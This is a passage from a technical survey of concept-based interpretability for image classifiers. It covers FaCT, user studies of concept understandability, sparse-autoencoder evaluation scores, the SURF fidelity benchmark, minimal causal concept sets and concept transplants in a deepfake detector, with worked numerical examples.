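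The deeper objection to prototypes is that two patches can be close together in activation space without looking alike. In the earlier two-unit layer, take the striped patch at (3, 3) as the prototype. The patch with both a wheel and grass, at (4, 4), is 1.4 away, while faint stripes at (1, 1) are 2.8 away, so the network scores the wheel on grass as more similar to the prototype. A person who sees the prototype and the wheel patch side by side will look for a resemblance and may settle on one the network didn't use. Xiao and colleagues show that accurate models can have prototypes that look meaningless or irrelevant to the class.

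### Tracing every contribution

FaCT, from Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, connects concepts to both the class score and the pixels by exact sums. It is built from B-cos layers, in which each unit computes

output = (w · x) × |cos(w, x)|ᴮ⁻¹

Here *x* is the input, *w* is a weight vector of length 1, and B is a number above 1 that increases the relative weight of inputs pointing in the same direction as *w*. With x = (3, 4), w = (1, 0) and B = 2, the weighted sum is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. For this input, the unit acts like a weighted sum with weights of (0.6, 0). A stack of such layers also reduces to one weighted sum for each image, with weights that change from image to image.

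Parchami-Araghi and colleagues insert a sparse autoencoder between two layers and pass only its reconstruction on to the rest of the network, so FaCT has to compute its answer from the latents. The autoencoder has no constants, so two exact sums hold:

logit = sum of the contributions of all concepts

concept activation = sum of the contributions of all pixels

In one photograph of a school bus, a concept for yellow contributed 4.3% of the logit. All classes share the same concepts, which helps explain mistakes. When FaCT classified a basketball photograph as volleyball, concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to the scores for both sports.

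The exact contribution of an input or concept can differ from the effect of removing it. In the example above, the second input contributes 0 to the output of 1.8, but changing that input from 4 to 0 raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore tested the contributions by deleting concepts in order of contribution, largest first. The logit and the accuracy fell faster than when they ranked concepts by gradients or by Sobol indices, the measure used in CRAFT. In earlier layers, part of the drop came from a few concepts that were active in every image, but ranking by contribution still worked best when they left those concepts in place.

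Inserting the autoencoder into two convolutional B-cos networks and a B-cos vision transformer lowered their ImageNet accuracy by less than 3%. The autoencoder added less than 0.2 milliseconds of computing time per image.

To measure whether a concept responds to similar things in different images, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues introduced the C²-score. For each image, they average DINOv2's vectors over the pixels that activated the concept, which gives one vector Eᵢ. They then compare all pairs of images:

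consistency = Σᵢ≠ⱼ SᵢSⱼ cos(Eᵢ, Eⱼ)

Sᵢ is the share of the concept's total activation that comes from image *i*. Subtracting the result for random heatmaps gives the C²-score. FaCT's concepts averaged 0.37, compared with 0.09 for the single units of a B-cos network. The score relies on DINOv2's measure of similarity, which could differ from a person's judgment, but its ranking of the concepts correlated positively with the ratings of all 38 people in a user study, and strongly with those of 20.

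In that study, participants saw the ten images that most activated a concept and rated the concept's interpretability from 1 to 5. FaCT's concepts scored well above single units in both early and late layers. Adding heatmaps of the contributing pixels raised the ratings of unclear early-layer concepts by about half a point. Part of that rise may be chance, because Parchami-Araghi and colleagues chose these concepts for scoring 2.5 or less without heatmaps, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when other people rate the same concepts.

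FaCT's concepts have no names at first. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues applied CLIP-Dissect to six of them and picked the best of the top three words for each. This gave "balls" and "jerseys" for two of the concepts behind the volleyball mistake, but "flexible" for the one that responded to limbs.

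## How can we tell whether people understand the concepts found?

People can feel that they understand a concept and still be wrong about it. The strongest evidence therefore comes from tasks that people can do well only if they understand the concept, such as predicting a model's answer. These studies are slow and expensive, so some researchers instead compare concepts with attributes that people have already labelled, and others compute scores meant to predict human judgments. These alternatives can cover thousands of concepts, but researchers need evidence that the results agree with human judgments.

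### Recognising a concept from examples

Zhang and colleagues tested ICE's concepts with 157 online participants. Each trial showed an image with one concept highlighted, next to five concepts from the same class, each illustrated by example images. Participants chose the concept they thought matched the highlighted region, and random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Each person saw concepts from only one method.

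| Network and images | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74% | 66% | 38% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 63% | 45% | 40% |
| ResNet-50, birds | 81% | 79% | 57% |

NMF was clearly better than PCA in all three settings, but its lead over clustering was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the PCA and NMF groups both reported an average confidence of 78%, but the PCA group was right only half as often, so measuring confidence alone would not have revealed the difference.

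Participants also named each concept in one or two words. On ImageNet, the names for NMF concepts were not significantly more alike than those for PCA concepts, so people can recognise a concept without agreeing on what to call it. The accuracy figures are somewhat optimistic because the test images came from the 10% that most strongly activated the concept, and because Zhang and colleagues excluded participants who scored below 20%.

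To test CRAFT, Fel and colleagues showed people five image crops from one class, four with the same concept and one with another, and asked them to pick the odd one out. Machine learning experts found it in 70% of trials and non-experts in 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. After CRAFT split the concepts into narrower ones, these figures rose to 75% and 67%, but only the non-experts' increase was statistically significant.

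Both tasks test whether the examples of a concept belong together. Someone can solve them by noticing which images look alike, without knowing how the concept affects the model's answer.

### Predicting the model's answer

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether explanations help people predict a model. Their 1,150 online participants studied five images, each with the model's answer and, for most groups, an explanation. They then predicted the model's answers for seven new images without seeing any explanations, and repeated the whole procedure twice with new images. An explanation's utility is

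utility = average accuracy after training with explanations / average accuracy after training without them

There were three tasks, each with two classes. In the first, the model distinguished huskies from wolves by relying on the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, it separated two families of leaves that are hard for non-experts to tell apart. In the third, ResNet-50 had to distinguish kit foxes from red foxes. Participants saw equal numbers of its correct and incorrect answers, so someone who named the right fox every time would predict its answer correctly only half the time.

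Colin and colleagues tested six heatmap methods. Fel and colleagues later ran the same tasks with ACE and CRAFT and compared the results with the earlier ones.

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best heatmap method for the task | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts with heatmaps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

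People trained with the full version of CRAFT correctly predicted 94% of the model's answers on huskies and wolves, compared with 62% for people trained without explanations. This is the best evidence in these studies that concepts can help people understand a model. On leaves, CRAFT was barely more useful than the best heatmaps. On foxes, people trained with CRAFT did worse than people trained without explanations (52% compared with 60%).

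The result for foxes is also a problem for a popular argument for concepts. Colin and colleagues found that heatmaps were least useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. They suggested that people needed to know which features the model used in those regions, as well as where the regions were. CRAFT provides that information, but it still didn't help with the foxes. Perhaps the concepts for the two foxes also look too similar, or people need more than 15 examples to learn such fine distinctions.

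Colin and colleagues also tested whether more faithful heatmaps were more useful to people. They measured faithfulness by deleting the pixels that a heatmap ranked highest and recording how far the class score fell. This measure didn't predict how useful the heatmaps were, and if anything the more faithful methods helped people less. The result might differ for concept explanations, but a good faithfulness score can't replace a study with people.

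### Predicting what activates a unit

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) examines whether larger vision models have units that are easier to understand. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images activated it more. More than 1,900 people took part, and the study covered 767 units in nine models.

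When people saw photographs as examples, they were right about 80% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither larger models nor larger training sets made the units easier to understand. A vision transformer and ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, scored slightly below GoogLeNet, the oldest network in the study. Artificial images generated to activate a unit as strongly as possible helped less than photographs did for every model.

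The 80% figure comes from an easy version of the task, because the two new images were among those with the highest and lowest activations in ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two of the models with slightly less extreme images, taking the strongly activating ones from the 99th percentile of activations. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with artificial examples it fell almost to chance. Units that were easy to understand in the first version were not necessarily easy to understand in the harder one.

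These results apply to single units. SAE latents might do better, but that would take the same experiment with latents, including the harder versions.

### Matching latents to labelled attributes

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, avoid new user studies by using labels that people have already provided. Their two collections are bird photographs with 312 attributes, such as a striped breast, and COCO photographs with 80 kinds of object. They treat each latent as either on or off for an image and compare this pattern with the labels:

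F1 = 2 × (images where the latent is on and the attribute is present) / (images where the latent is on + images with the attribute)

One latent is often not enough, because an SAE may split an attribute among several. Klotz and colleagues therefore build a small group of latents. They first pick the latent that best fits the labels and set aside the images where it is on. They then pick the latent that best fits the remaining labelled images, and repeat this until adding another latent no longer improves the group's F1 score or the group reaches its maximum size, usually three.

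Suppose images 1 to 5 show birds with striped breasts. Latent A is on for images 1, 2 and 3, latent B for images 1 and 2, and latent C for images 4, 5 and 6.

| Latents | Images where at least one is on | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 0.75 |
| B | 1, 2 | 0.57 |
| C | 4, 5, 6 | 0.50 |
| A and B | 1, 2, 3 | 0.75 |
| A and C | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.91 |

The program picks A first. That leaves only images 4 and 5 to explain, so it adds C, even though B has a higher score on its own. In the experiments, groups of latents chosen this way consistently matched the labels better than single latents did. But the groups did much worse than linear classifiers trained to detect the attributes from the same CLIP vectors, so the vectors contain information about the attributes that the latents don't isolate.

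As with Network Dissection, this method can find only concepts that people have labelled. Some bird attributes are also very specific, such as orange upperparts. The latents matched to that attribute were active for birds with orange underparts too. These activations count as errors, although "orange" would be a good name for what the latents detect.

### Changing one attribute at a time

A latent can match a label because it responds to something that usually accompanies the attribute. For example, the latent that best matched "sports ball" in one SAE was most active on four tennis pictures, one of which showed no ball. To detect such cases, Klotz and colleagues used an image editor to make pairs of pictures that differ in a single attribute. They made 2,933 pairs of bird pictures, where the bird's breast might be solid in one picture and spotted in the other. They also made 2,534 pairs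 of COCO photographs in which one kind of object is missing from the second picture.

The matched latents should switch on when their attribute appears and off when it disappears. Suppose the editor changes a bird's breast from solid to striped in ten pictures. After the edit, the group of latents for "striped" switches on in six pictures and off in one, so its average change is 0.5. The group for "solid" switches off in four and on in one, so its average change is −0.3. The score is the first change minus the second, or 0.8. A perfect score would be 2 for the bird pictures and 1 for COCO, where the editor only removes things.

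Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded worse to the edits. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's vectors for the bird photographs, the match improved up to 2,048 latents, while the response peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. On COCO, three of the four SAE types eventually showed the same pattern as the dictionaries grew. The effect was weaker with DINOv2, and one type, the Matryoshka SAE, responded best to the bird edits at the largest sizes.

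Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes. That advice fits their experiments, which used whole-image vectors and at most 4,096 latents, but may not apply to the much larger dictionaries that other researchers train on patches. The edits are also imperfect. When Klotz and colleagues checked a sample of the bird pairs that their automatic filter had accepted, they rejected about 11%.

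### Scoring how alike the images are

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, propose a score that needs no labels. It measures how similar the images that activate a latent look to another network, usually DINOv2. The monosemanticity score is an average over all pairs of images, in which each pair counts in proportion to the product of its activations:

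MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

Here aₙ is the latent's activation on image *n*, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and sₙₘ is the cosine similarity between the DINOv2 vectors of images *n* and *m*. Suppose a latent has activations of 1 on two koala pictures, 0.5 on a picture of a ruler and 0 on everything else. If the koalas have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the ruler, the score is (0.9 + 0.05 + 0.05) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. Without the ruler, it would be 0.9. The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the sum of the weights, which could not produce the scores of 1.00 that the paper reports, so Pach and colleagues presumably computed the weighted average.

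A study with 71 participants and 1,000 questions checked the score against human judgment. Each question showed the top images of two units or latents and asked which set was more focused on one thing. The majority of three answers agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 94% when the two scores differed by 0.8 to 0.9, but only 56%, close to guessing, when they differed by less than 0.1. The score can therefore be used to distinguish a clear latent from a jumbled one, but it is of little use for comparing two latents of similar quality.

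The highest score of any original unit in the tested CLIP layers was 0.01, while the best SAE latents scored at least 0.57, even when the SAE had no more latents than the layer had units. Larger dictionaries produced higher maximum scores. Some increase is expected because the best of 50,000 latents tends to beat the best of 1,000, and a higher maximum doesn't show that the typical latent improves. A high score also doesn't show which shared feature a latent detects. For koala pictures, it could be the animal, its grey fur or the eucalyptus trees.

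### A language model in place of the participant

Chiaburu and colleagues use a language model to do what the participants in Zimmermann and colleagues' study did, which is to learn what activates something and then predict its activations. They adapted this method from research on language models:

- A captioning model, LLaVA, describes each cell of a 4 by 4 grid laid over the image.
- A language model, Gemma, reads the captions for five images that strongly activate a latent, along with the activation in each cell, and describes the latent in a sentence.
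- Gemma then uses that description to predict the activations in ten other images, five with high activations and five chosen at random, again from captions alone.
- The latent's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Gemma's description of one latent was "green vegetation", with details about leaves and grass, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.76 with the latent's activations. When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions as a check, the average score for one SAE fell from 0.35 to about zero.

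People also did the task, seeing the images instead of captions. Sixteen participants gave usable answers about two latents, one for branches and one for water. Across 14 images, their scores correlated with Gemma's at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87), so the true agreement could be anywhere from weak to strong. Two latents are also too few to show whether the method ranks latents in the same order as people would, which a researcher comparing SAEs needs to know.

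Gemma also did better than the participants, scoring 0.66 for branches and 0.88 for water, while people averaged 0.51 and 0.63. So a high score could mean that a language model can predict a latent that people would still find difficult.

### Good reconstruction, low scores

Chiaburu and colleagues then scored 27 SAEs, covering three SAE types, three image models and three collections of photographs. All of them reconstructed the activations well, explaining 89 to 99% of the variance, but their average language-model scores were only 0.02 to 0.43. The TopK SAE with the lowest score still explained 95% of the variance, so we can't judge from reconstruction quality whether anyone can describe the latents.

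Some of the low scores may come from unusual settings. The TopK SAEs kept 20% of their 12,288 latents active, or about 2,500 per patch, while other researchers often allow 32. The SAEs with an L1 penalty had about half their latents active. The matching pursuit SAEs used at most 100 latents per patch, and they scored higher than the TopK SAEs in all nine comparisons.

Captioning may lower the scores too. If a latent responds to the density of spots and the captions only contain the word "spotted", Gemma can't predict its activations, however clear the pattern is in the images. The grid can also cut an object into pieces that the captioning model doesn't recognise. Most of the words in Gemma's descriptions were rather generic. A larger language model didn't help, since versions of Gemma 4 with 4 billion and 26 billion parameters both scored 0.33. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that a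 low score can't be blamed on the latent alone, and suggest using models that take the images as input. Gu and colleagues' results support this idea, since photographs helped their language model more than a text description did.

Chiaburu and colleagues also compared seven measures, including reconstruction, sparsity and the monosemanticity score, across the 27 SAEs. Most pairs of measures were at best moderately correlated, and the monosemanticity score was not clearly related to the language-model score. They conclude that no single measure is enough to show that a vision SAE is interpretable.

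The formula they used for the monosemanticity score probably contributed to this result. They followed the printed version, which divides by the number of image pairs. A latent that is fully active on 10 of 1,000 images and off on the rest then can't score more than 90/999,000, or 0.00009, even if the ten images are identical. This version penalises latents for being rarely active, and the sparsest SAEs did get the lowest scores in every comparison. Recomputing the correlations with the weighted average would show how far the two measures disagree without this penalty.

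### Do trained SAEs beat random ones?

A useful measure of interpretability should give a trained SAE a higher score than one with random weights. Klotz and colleagues tested whether their own two measures and three existing ones do this on CLIP's image vectors. FMS measures how well latents predict labelled attributes, and CKNNA measures whether images keep the same nearest neighbours after the SAE encodes them.

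| Measure | Birds | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Match with labelled attributes | Trained SAEs clearly higher | Trained SAEs clearly higher |
| Response to edited images | Trained SAEs clearly higher | Trained SAEs clearly higher |
| Monosemanticity score, averaged over latents | Little difference | Little difference |
| FMS | Little difference | Trained SAEs higher |
| CKNNA | Untrained SAE higher | Untrained SAE higher |

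The response to edits best separated the trained SAE from the untrained one, for which it fell almost to zero. The match with labels needs a correction, because a large untrained dictionary contains some latents that fit an attribute by chance. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the untrained SAE's score when they compare dictionary sizes. Their test is a little unfair to the monosemanticity score, which Pach and colleagues designed for judging individual latents. But it means that a high average monosemanticity score is weak evidence that training found anything meaningful.

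*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov et al., 2026) uses a more demanding baseline, in which part of the SAE stays random and the rest is trained. One version freezes the decoder's directions, and another freezes the encoder. When classifiers used five latents at a time to detect a property, these SAEs scored only 3 to 8% below fully trained ones. A version whose decoder directions could move slightly from their random starting points came close to fully trained SAEs on other measures, and sometimes did better.

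Those measures come from work on language models, so the result doesn't carry over directly to vision. Klotz and colleagues showed that trained vision SAEs contain more than an entirely random one, but they did not test a vision SAE with random directions and a trained encoder, which could learn when to use whichever directions happen to help. Running the edited bird pictures through such an SAE would show how much the learned directions contribute.

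## Do concept explanations match what the network computes?

To measure fidelity, researchers need a way to get from an explanation back to an output. A surrogate provides one. It is a formula *s* that receives only the explanation E(x) of an image *x*, such as its concept strengths and their importances, and returns a score for each class. The fidelity error is the average difference between the surrogate's output and the model's output f(x):

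error = average over images of d(f(x), s(E(x)))

where *d* measures the difference between two outputs. Kumar and Ahuja, who use this definition, call an explanation completely faithful if its surrogate reproduces the model's output for every possible image. The error depends on the choice of *s* and *d* as well as on the explanation. Kumar and Ahuja found that seven methods for discovering concepts had each come with a different fidelity test, and that nobody had compared the tests with one another.

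Concept bottleneck models and FaCT, by Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, need no surrogate because their explanations are steps in the computation. Leakage can still make a bottleneck model's concept names misleading.

### Deleting concepts

The most common tests remove the concepts that an explanation ranks highest and measure how far the class score or the accuracy falls. A steep fall counts as evidence that the ranking is right. To remove a concept, ACE covers its pixels with grey, and MCD fills them in with plausible content. CRAFT sets the concept's strength to zero and rebuilds the activations without it. CDISCO, which finds directions with a method related to principal component analysis, can also set the network weights connected with a concept to zero.

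Kumar and Ahuja consider all of these tests unreliable, partly because it is unclear how to delete one concept without affecting others. Suppose the direction for stripes is (1, 0), the direction for grass is (0.6, 0.8), and a patch has activations of (2, 1). Its grass score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting the stripes leaves (0, 1), which lowers the grass score to 0.8. Changing the activations to (0, 2.5) instead removes the stripes and keeps the grass score at 2, but 2.5 may be higher than the second unit reaches on any real patch.

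Deletion can also create inputs unlike any real image. A network trained only on photographs may behave unpredictably when a grey shape covers part of one, so the score may fall because the image is unfamiliar rather than because the concept mattered. Kumar and Ahuja cite an attack that exploited this by changing how a model behaved on unrealistic inputs, which hid its reliance on undesirable features of ordinary inputs.

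*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) summarises several repairs for tests that delete pixels. ROAR retrains the model on the altered images so that they are no longer unfamiliar, but the retrained model may learn to use features that the original ignored. The developers of ROAD found that the shape of the deleted area can itself reveal the class. For example, a bicycle-shaped hole suggests a bicycle. ROAD therefore fills in the missing pixels and does not retrain the model. An image editor like the one Astolfi and colleagues used can produce more realistic deletions.

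If a program deletes a concept by rebuilding the activations from the remaining concepts, it also loses everything the concepts never captured, and the network's answer may change for that reason. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026), which explains why a network chose one class over another, therefore adds a second test that removes only the concept's direction from the original activations.

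### Rebuilding the activations

ICE measures how much its concepts miss by rebuilding the activation vector from the concept strengths, passing the result through the rest of the network, and comparing the new output with the original. It reports the relative error in the logit of the correct class and the share of images for which the top class stays the same.

ConceptSHAP, another discovery method, has a similar test but learns how to rebuild the activations. Its decoder is a small neural network with one hidden layer, trained to turn concept strengths into activations from which the original network gives the right answer. The completeness score is

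completeness = (accuracy after rebuilding − accuracy of guessing) / (original accuracy − accuracy of guessing)

If the network is right 90% of the time with its original activations and 70% of the time with the rebuilt ones, and guessing would be right 10% of the time, completeness is (70 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 0.75. ConceptSHAP looks for directions that make this score high, then measures each concept's importance by its Shapley value, which is the average amount the concept adds to the score across all possible orders of adding the concepts.

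Kumar and Ahuja object that nobody reading the explanation could do these computations. A person who sees "stripes: high, grass: low" can't rebuild 2,048 activations from it, so a low error does not show that the explanation leads to the answer. Both tests also ignore the importances, which the user sees, and judge only one class per image. A learned decoder may also compensate for poor concepts, as the classifiers trained on random bottlenecks did.

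The auditing method in *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) is further from anything a reader could compute. It alters regions of a retinal photograph, records how the concept scores change, and fits an XGBoost model, a large set of decision trees, to predict those changes. With concepts from a medical segmentation model, the fit explained 85% of the variance. That figure measures how well the trees predict the concept scores from the altered regions, not how well the concepts predict a diagnosis.

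### A surrogate simple enough to compute by hand

Kumar and Ahuja propose SURF (surrogate faithfulness), which multiplies each concept's strength by its importance and adds up the results:

ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ pᵢₖ

Here ŷᵢ is the surrogate's logit for class *i*, pᵢₖ is the strength of that class's concept *k* in the image, and αᵢₖ is the concept's importance. The formula has no trainable parameters and computes each logit as a weighted sum, as the network's final layer does.

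SURF measures two errors. The logit error is the average of |yᵢ − ŷᵢ| over all classes and images, where yᵢ is the model's logit. For the probability error, softmax turns both sets of logits into probabilities, and the error is half the sum of the absolute differences:

probability error = ½ Σᵢ |probability from the model − probability from the surrogate|

This is the share of probability that would have to move between classes to make the two outputs equal, so it lies between 0 and 1.

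Suppose an image has a strength of 2 for stripes and 1 for grass, and three classes share these two concepts.

| Class | Importance of stripes | Importance of grass | Surrogate's logit | Model's logit | Surrogate's probability | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 1.5 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.844 | 0.705 |
| Tiger | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.114 | 0.035 |
| Horse | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.042 | 0.259 |

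The logit error is (0 + 1 + 2) / 3 = 1, and the probability error is 0.22. The explanation ranks "tiger" second, while the model gives "horse" a much higher probability than "tiger". A test of only the zebra logit or the top class would show no error.

Kumar and Ahuja use both the logit error and the probability error because either one alone can miss mistakes. The logit error counts every class equally, so a large mistake about the predicted class can go unnoticed among a hundred small ones. The probability error mostly reflects the few classes with high probabilities.

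### Checking the measures with random explanations

No one has a set of real explanations whose fidelity is known, so Kumar and Ahuja made three artificial ones. In the perfect explanation, each class has one concept, which is the direction of that class's weight vector, and the concept's importance is the vector's length. The partly random explanation keeps these directions but draws the importances at random. The fully random explanation draws both at random. A sound measure of fidelity should give zero error for the perfect explanation and larger errors as the randomness increases.

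They ran the check on a ResNet-50 that they had further trained on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs in 101 classes. The table shows the probability error for each surrogate, averaged over ten runs.

| Surrogate | Perfect | Random importances | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| ICE's reconstruction | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP's decoder | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |

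Only SURF produced the expected order. ICE's surrogate gave random importances a perfect score because it never uses importances. ConceptSHAP's decoder did better with random concepts than with perfect ones. The perfect concept strengths contain all the information needed to compute the logits, so the decoder must have failed with the perfect concepts. A version with a different training objective scored 0.883 in all three settings.

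The check also shows that agreement on the top class can be weak evidence that a surrogate matches the model. With random importances, SURF's surrogate still picked the model's top class for 97.5% of images, but the rest of its output was badly wrong.

SURF has an advantage in this check because the perfect explanation is the final layer written in SURF's form. The result shows that SURF meets the minimum requirement of responding to errors in both the directions and the importances, but not that it ranks real explanations correctly.

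### Seven methods on one benchmark

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven discovery methods on the same network, with five concepts per class. Their sparse autoencoder learned 505 directions, the same total as the other methods, but all classes shared these directions and it used five at a time. In the table, rank correlation measures how similarly the model and the surrogate order the 101 classes, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

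| Method | Probability error | Same top class | Logit error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% | 1.04 | 0.366 |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% | 1.97 | 0.149 |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% | 2.60 | 0.145 |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% | 3.33 | 0.093 |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% | 3.19 | 0.068 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% | 3.28 | 0.005 |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% | 3.40 | 0.002 |

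ICE agrees with the network's top class for 98.9% of images, but on average 63% of its probability is on the wrong classes. This is possible because ICE's concepts for a class come only from images of that class. On an image of a beaver, the beaver concepts are strong and give the highest score. The scores of the other 100 classes come from concepts that ICE never fitted to beavers, so they are only weakly related to the network's logits, which explains the low rank correlation.

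Kumar and Ahuja give this as one of two reasons for the low fidelity. The other is that most methods do not require their concepts to add up to the logit. ICE and MCD do, but their concepts reach the logit only with a remainder that has no meaning for people. SURF leaves the remainder out because a user can't see it in the explanation.

The sparse autoencoder also had the lowest probability error on two other networks, InceptionV3 (0.226) and VGG11 (0.567). On VGG11, though, its surrogate matched the network's top class for only 62.4% of images, compared with 93.7% for ICE, so the choice between them there depends on whether matching the probabilities or the top class matters more.

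Kumar and Ahuja tested how well the concepts reproduced a network's yes-or-no answers about attributes in face photographs. MCD's surrogate matched 96.6% of these answers, the autoencoder's 81.9%, ICE's 76.1% and CRAFT's 19.6%. For a vision transformer that estimates a person's age, the autoencoder's surrogate differed from the network's estimates by 3.67 years on average, while the network's own error was about five years.

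Adding concepts improved fidelity only slightly or reduced it for CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE. For MCD and HU-MCD, fidelity rose steadily and then levelled off, which gives a natural point to stop adding concepts. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD only when both used few concepts, although its developers had claimed a general advantage based on a deletion test.

### What a defender can answer

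A defender of ICE or CRAFT can reply that SURF tests their explanations on logits they are not meant to explain. Someone who wants to know why the zebra logit is high needs the concepts behind that logit, not the other 100. ICE's explanation of a zebra image doesn't cover the accordion class, for example. On this view, the fair measure is the error in the predicted class's logit, which the benchmark doesn't report separately. The reply is weaker if the user asks why the model is 70% sure, or why it chose "zebra" over "horse", because a probability depends on every logit and a comparison depends on at least two.

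The surrogate also treats every importance as a weight, but some importances are not weights. CRAFT, for example, uses Sobol indices, which are shares of variance. In the earlier example of stripes and grass, the zebra logit was 5, but SURF would add the Sobol indices, 0.94 and 0.06, to get 1. The surrogate's logits would then be too small and too similar, so softmax would spread the probability over all classes. CRAFT's results are consistent with this. Its two errors are almost the same as those of the fully random explanation (3.17 and 0.883), yet it matches the top class for 90.6% of images, compared with 1.3% for the random one.

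CRAFT's strengths and Sobol indices can't be negative, so nothing in its sums can count as evidence against an attribute. That probably explains why its surrogate did worse than coin flips on the face attributes. For MCD, by contrast, Kumar and Ahuja computed the importances directly from the class weights, which puts them in the right units.

Multiplying each method's logits by a single fitted constant before the comparison would separate errors of scale from errors in the concepts. Scale can't be the whole problem, because it doesn't affect rank correlation, and CRAFT's rank correlation was only 0.068. But most of the 101 classes have probabilities close to zero, and their order matters little to a user.

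Critics could also question the decision to drop the remainder. An explanation that lists contributions of 2.7 from stripes, 0.7 from grass and 1.5 from unnamed features is incomplete, but the user can see how much is missing. SURF gives it the same score as an explanation that leaves out the 1.5.

The benchmark covers only the final linear layer, as Kumar and Ahuja acknowledge. A weighted sum is the right form for that layer, but most of the processing needed to recognise a zebra happens in earlier layers, where the relation between a concept and the logit is not linear and SURF doesn't apply. So a high SURF error is good evidence that a reader can't compute the network's full output from the concepts shown, but a low error gives no information about how the network detected those concepts.

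### The smallest sets of concepts that matter

Causal tests can reach further than the final layer. They change concepts inside the network and let the rest of it compute a new answer, so they need no surrogate. Removing one concept at a time can be misleading, however. Suppose a model answers "zebra" when

3 × stripes + 2 × mane + grass > 2.5

and an image contains all three concepts, each with a value of 1. Removing any one of them leaves at least 3, so the answer stays the same and none of the concepts seems to matter. But stripes alone are enough for "zebra", as are the mane and grass together. To change the answer, one has to remove stripes and the mane, or stripes and the grass.

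Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, search for two kinds of concept sets. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the model's answer when the method erases all the others. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose removal changes the answer. "Minimal" means that no concept can be left out of the set, so one image can have many explanations of different sizes.

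Each concept is a word from a list of 150 to 300, and CLIP's text encoder provides its direction. A learned linear map translates another network's activations into CLIP's space, where the program erases concepts. A second map translates the result back, and the rest of the network classifies it. To avoid testing every combination of concepts, Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the answer away from the original one. In a real network, a restored concept could count against the class, but they report evidence that the assumption mostly holds.

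They compare three ways to erase a concept:

- Their own method sets the score of each erased concept to zero and keeps the scores of the others, as the vector (0, 2.5) did in the example with stripes and grass.
- The SpLiCE method rewrites the vector as a sum of words and drops the erased ones.
- LEACE uses labelled images to find the smallest change after which no linear classifier can detect the concept.

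The choice of erasure method greatly affects what the search finds. On the same network and images, the most thorough search found an average of 1,602 contrastive sets per correctly classified car image with the first method, 56 with SpLiCE and 167 with LEACE.

A few sets explained most images, though. Canizales and colleagues looked for sets that explained a whole group of images, such as all correctly classified cats or all lakes that a network had mistaken for pasture. In each of the four groups they report in most detail, five or fewer sets explained every image with at least one of the erasure methods. Sets of one or two concepts explained more images than larger sets. The most common sets also stayed largely the same when the researchers split a group's images in half.

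Some of the common sets were strange. For satellite images of annual crops, CLIP's included "fairy" and "coal", and one for ships combined "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". A success in this test shows that removing a direction changes the answer, but does not establish that the direction stands for its word. The direction for "coal" may capture any dark, rough texture, and the linear maps add errors too. Canizales and colleagues suggest that poor maps may be why VGG networks had the least plausible explanations. Repeating the search with directions for randomly chosen words would show how often an irrelevant direction can change an answer.

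### Transplanting concepts between faces

Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026), in *Why Fake?*, moved concepts from one image to another inside a deepfake detector, a convolutional network that classifies faces as real or fake. They learned 16 concepts in a late layer without labels. Each concept has one direction for detecting it and another for the change it makes to the activations, in line with Pahde and colleagues' finding that the two differ. They named each concept after a facial region and the concept's effect on the answer, such as "fake-mouth" and "real-nose".

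They write an image's activations as X = B + Su. B is a neutral version in which every concept lies exactly at its detection threshold, the columns of S are the concept directions, and *u* holds the concept strengths. The transplant combines the neutral part of a source image with the strengths of a target image:

X_new = B_source + S u_target

If the concepts determine the answer, the detector should now classify the source as it classified the target. It did so in 87.34% of cases.

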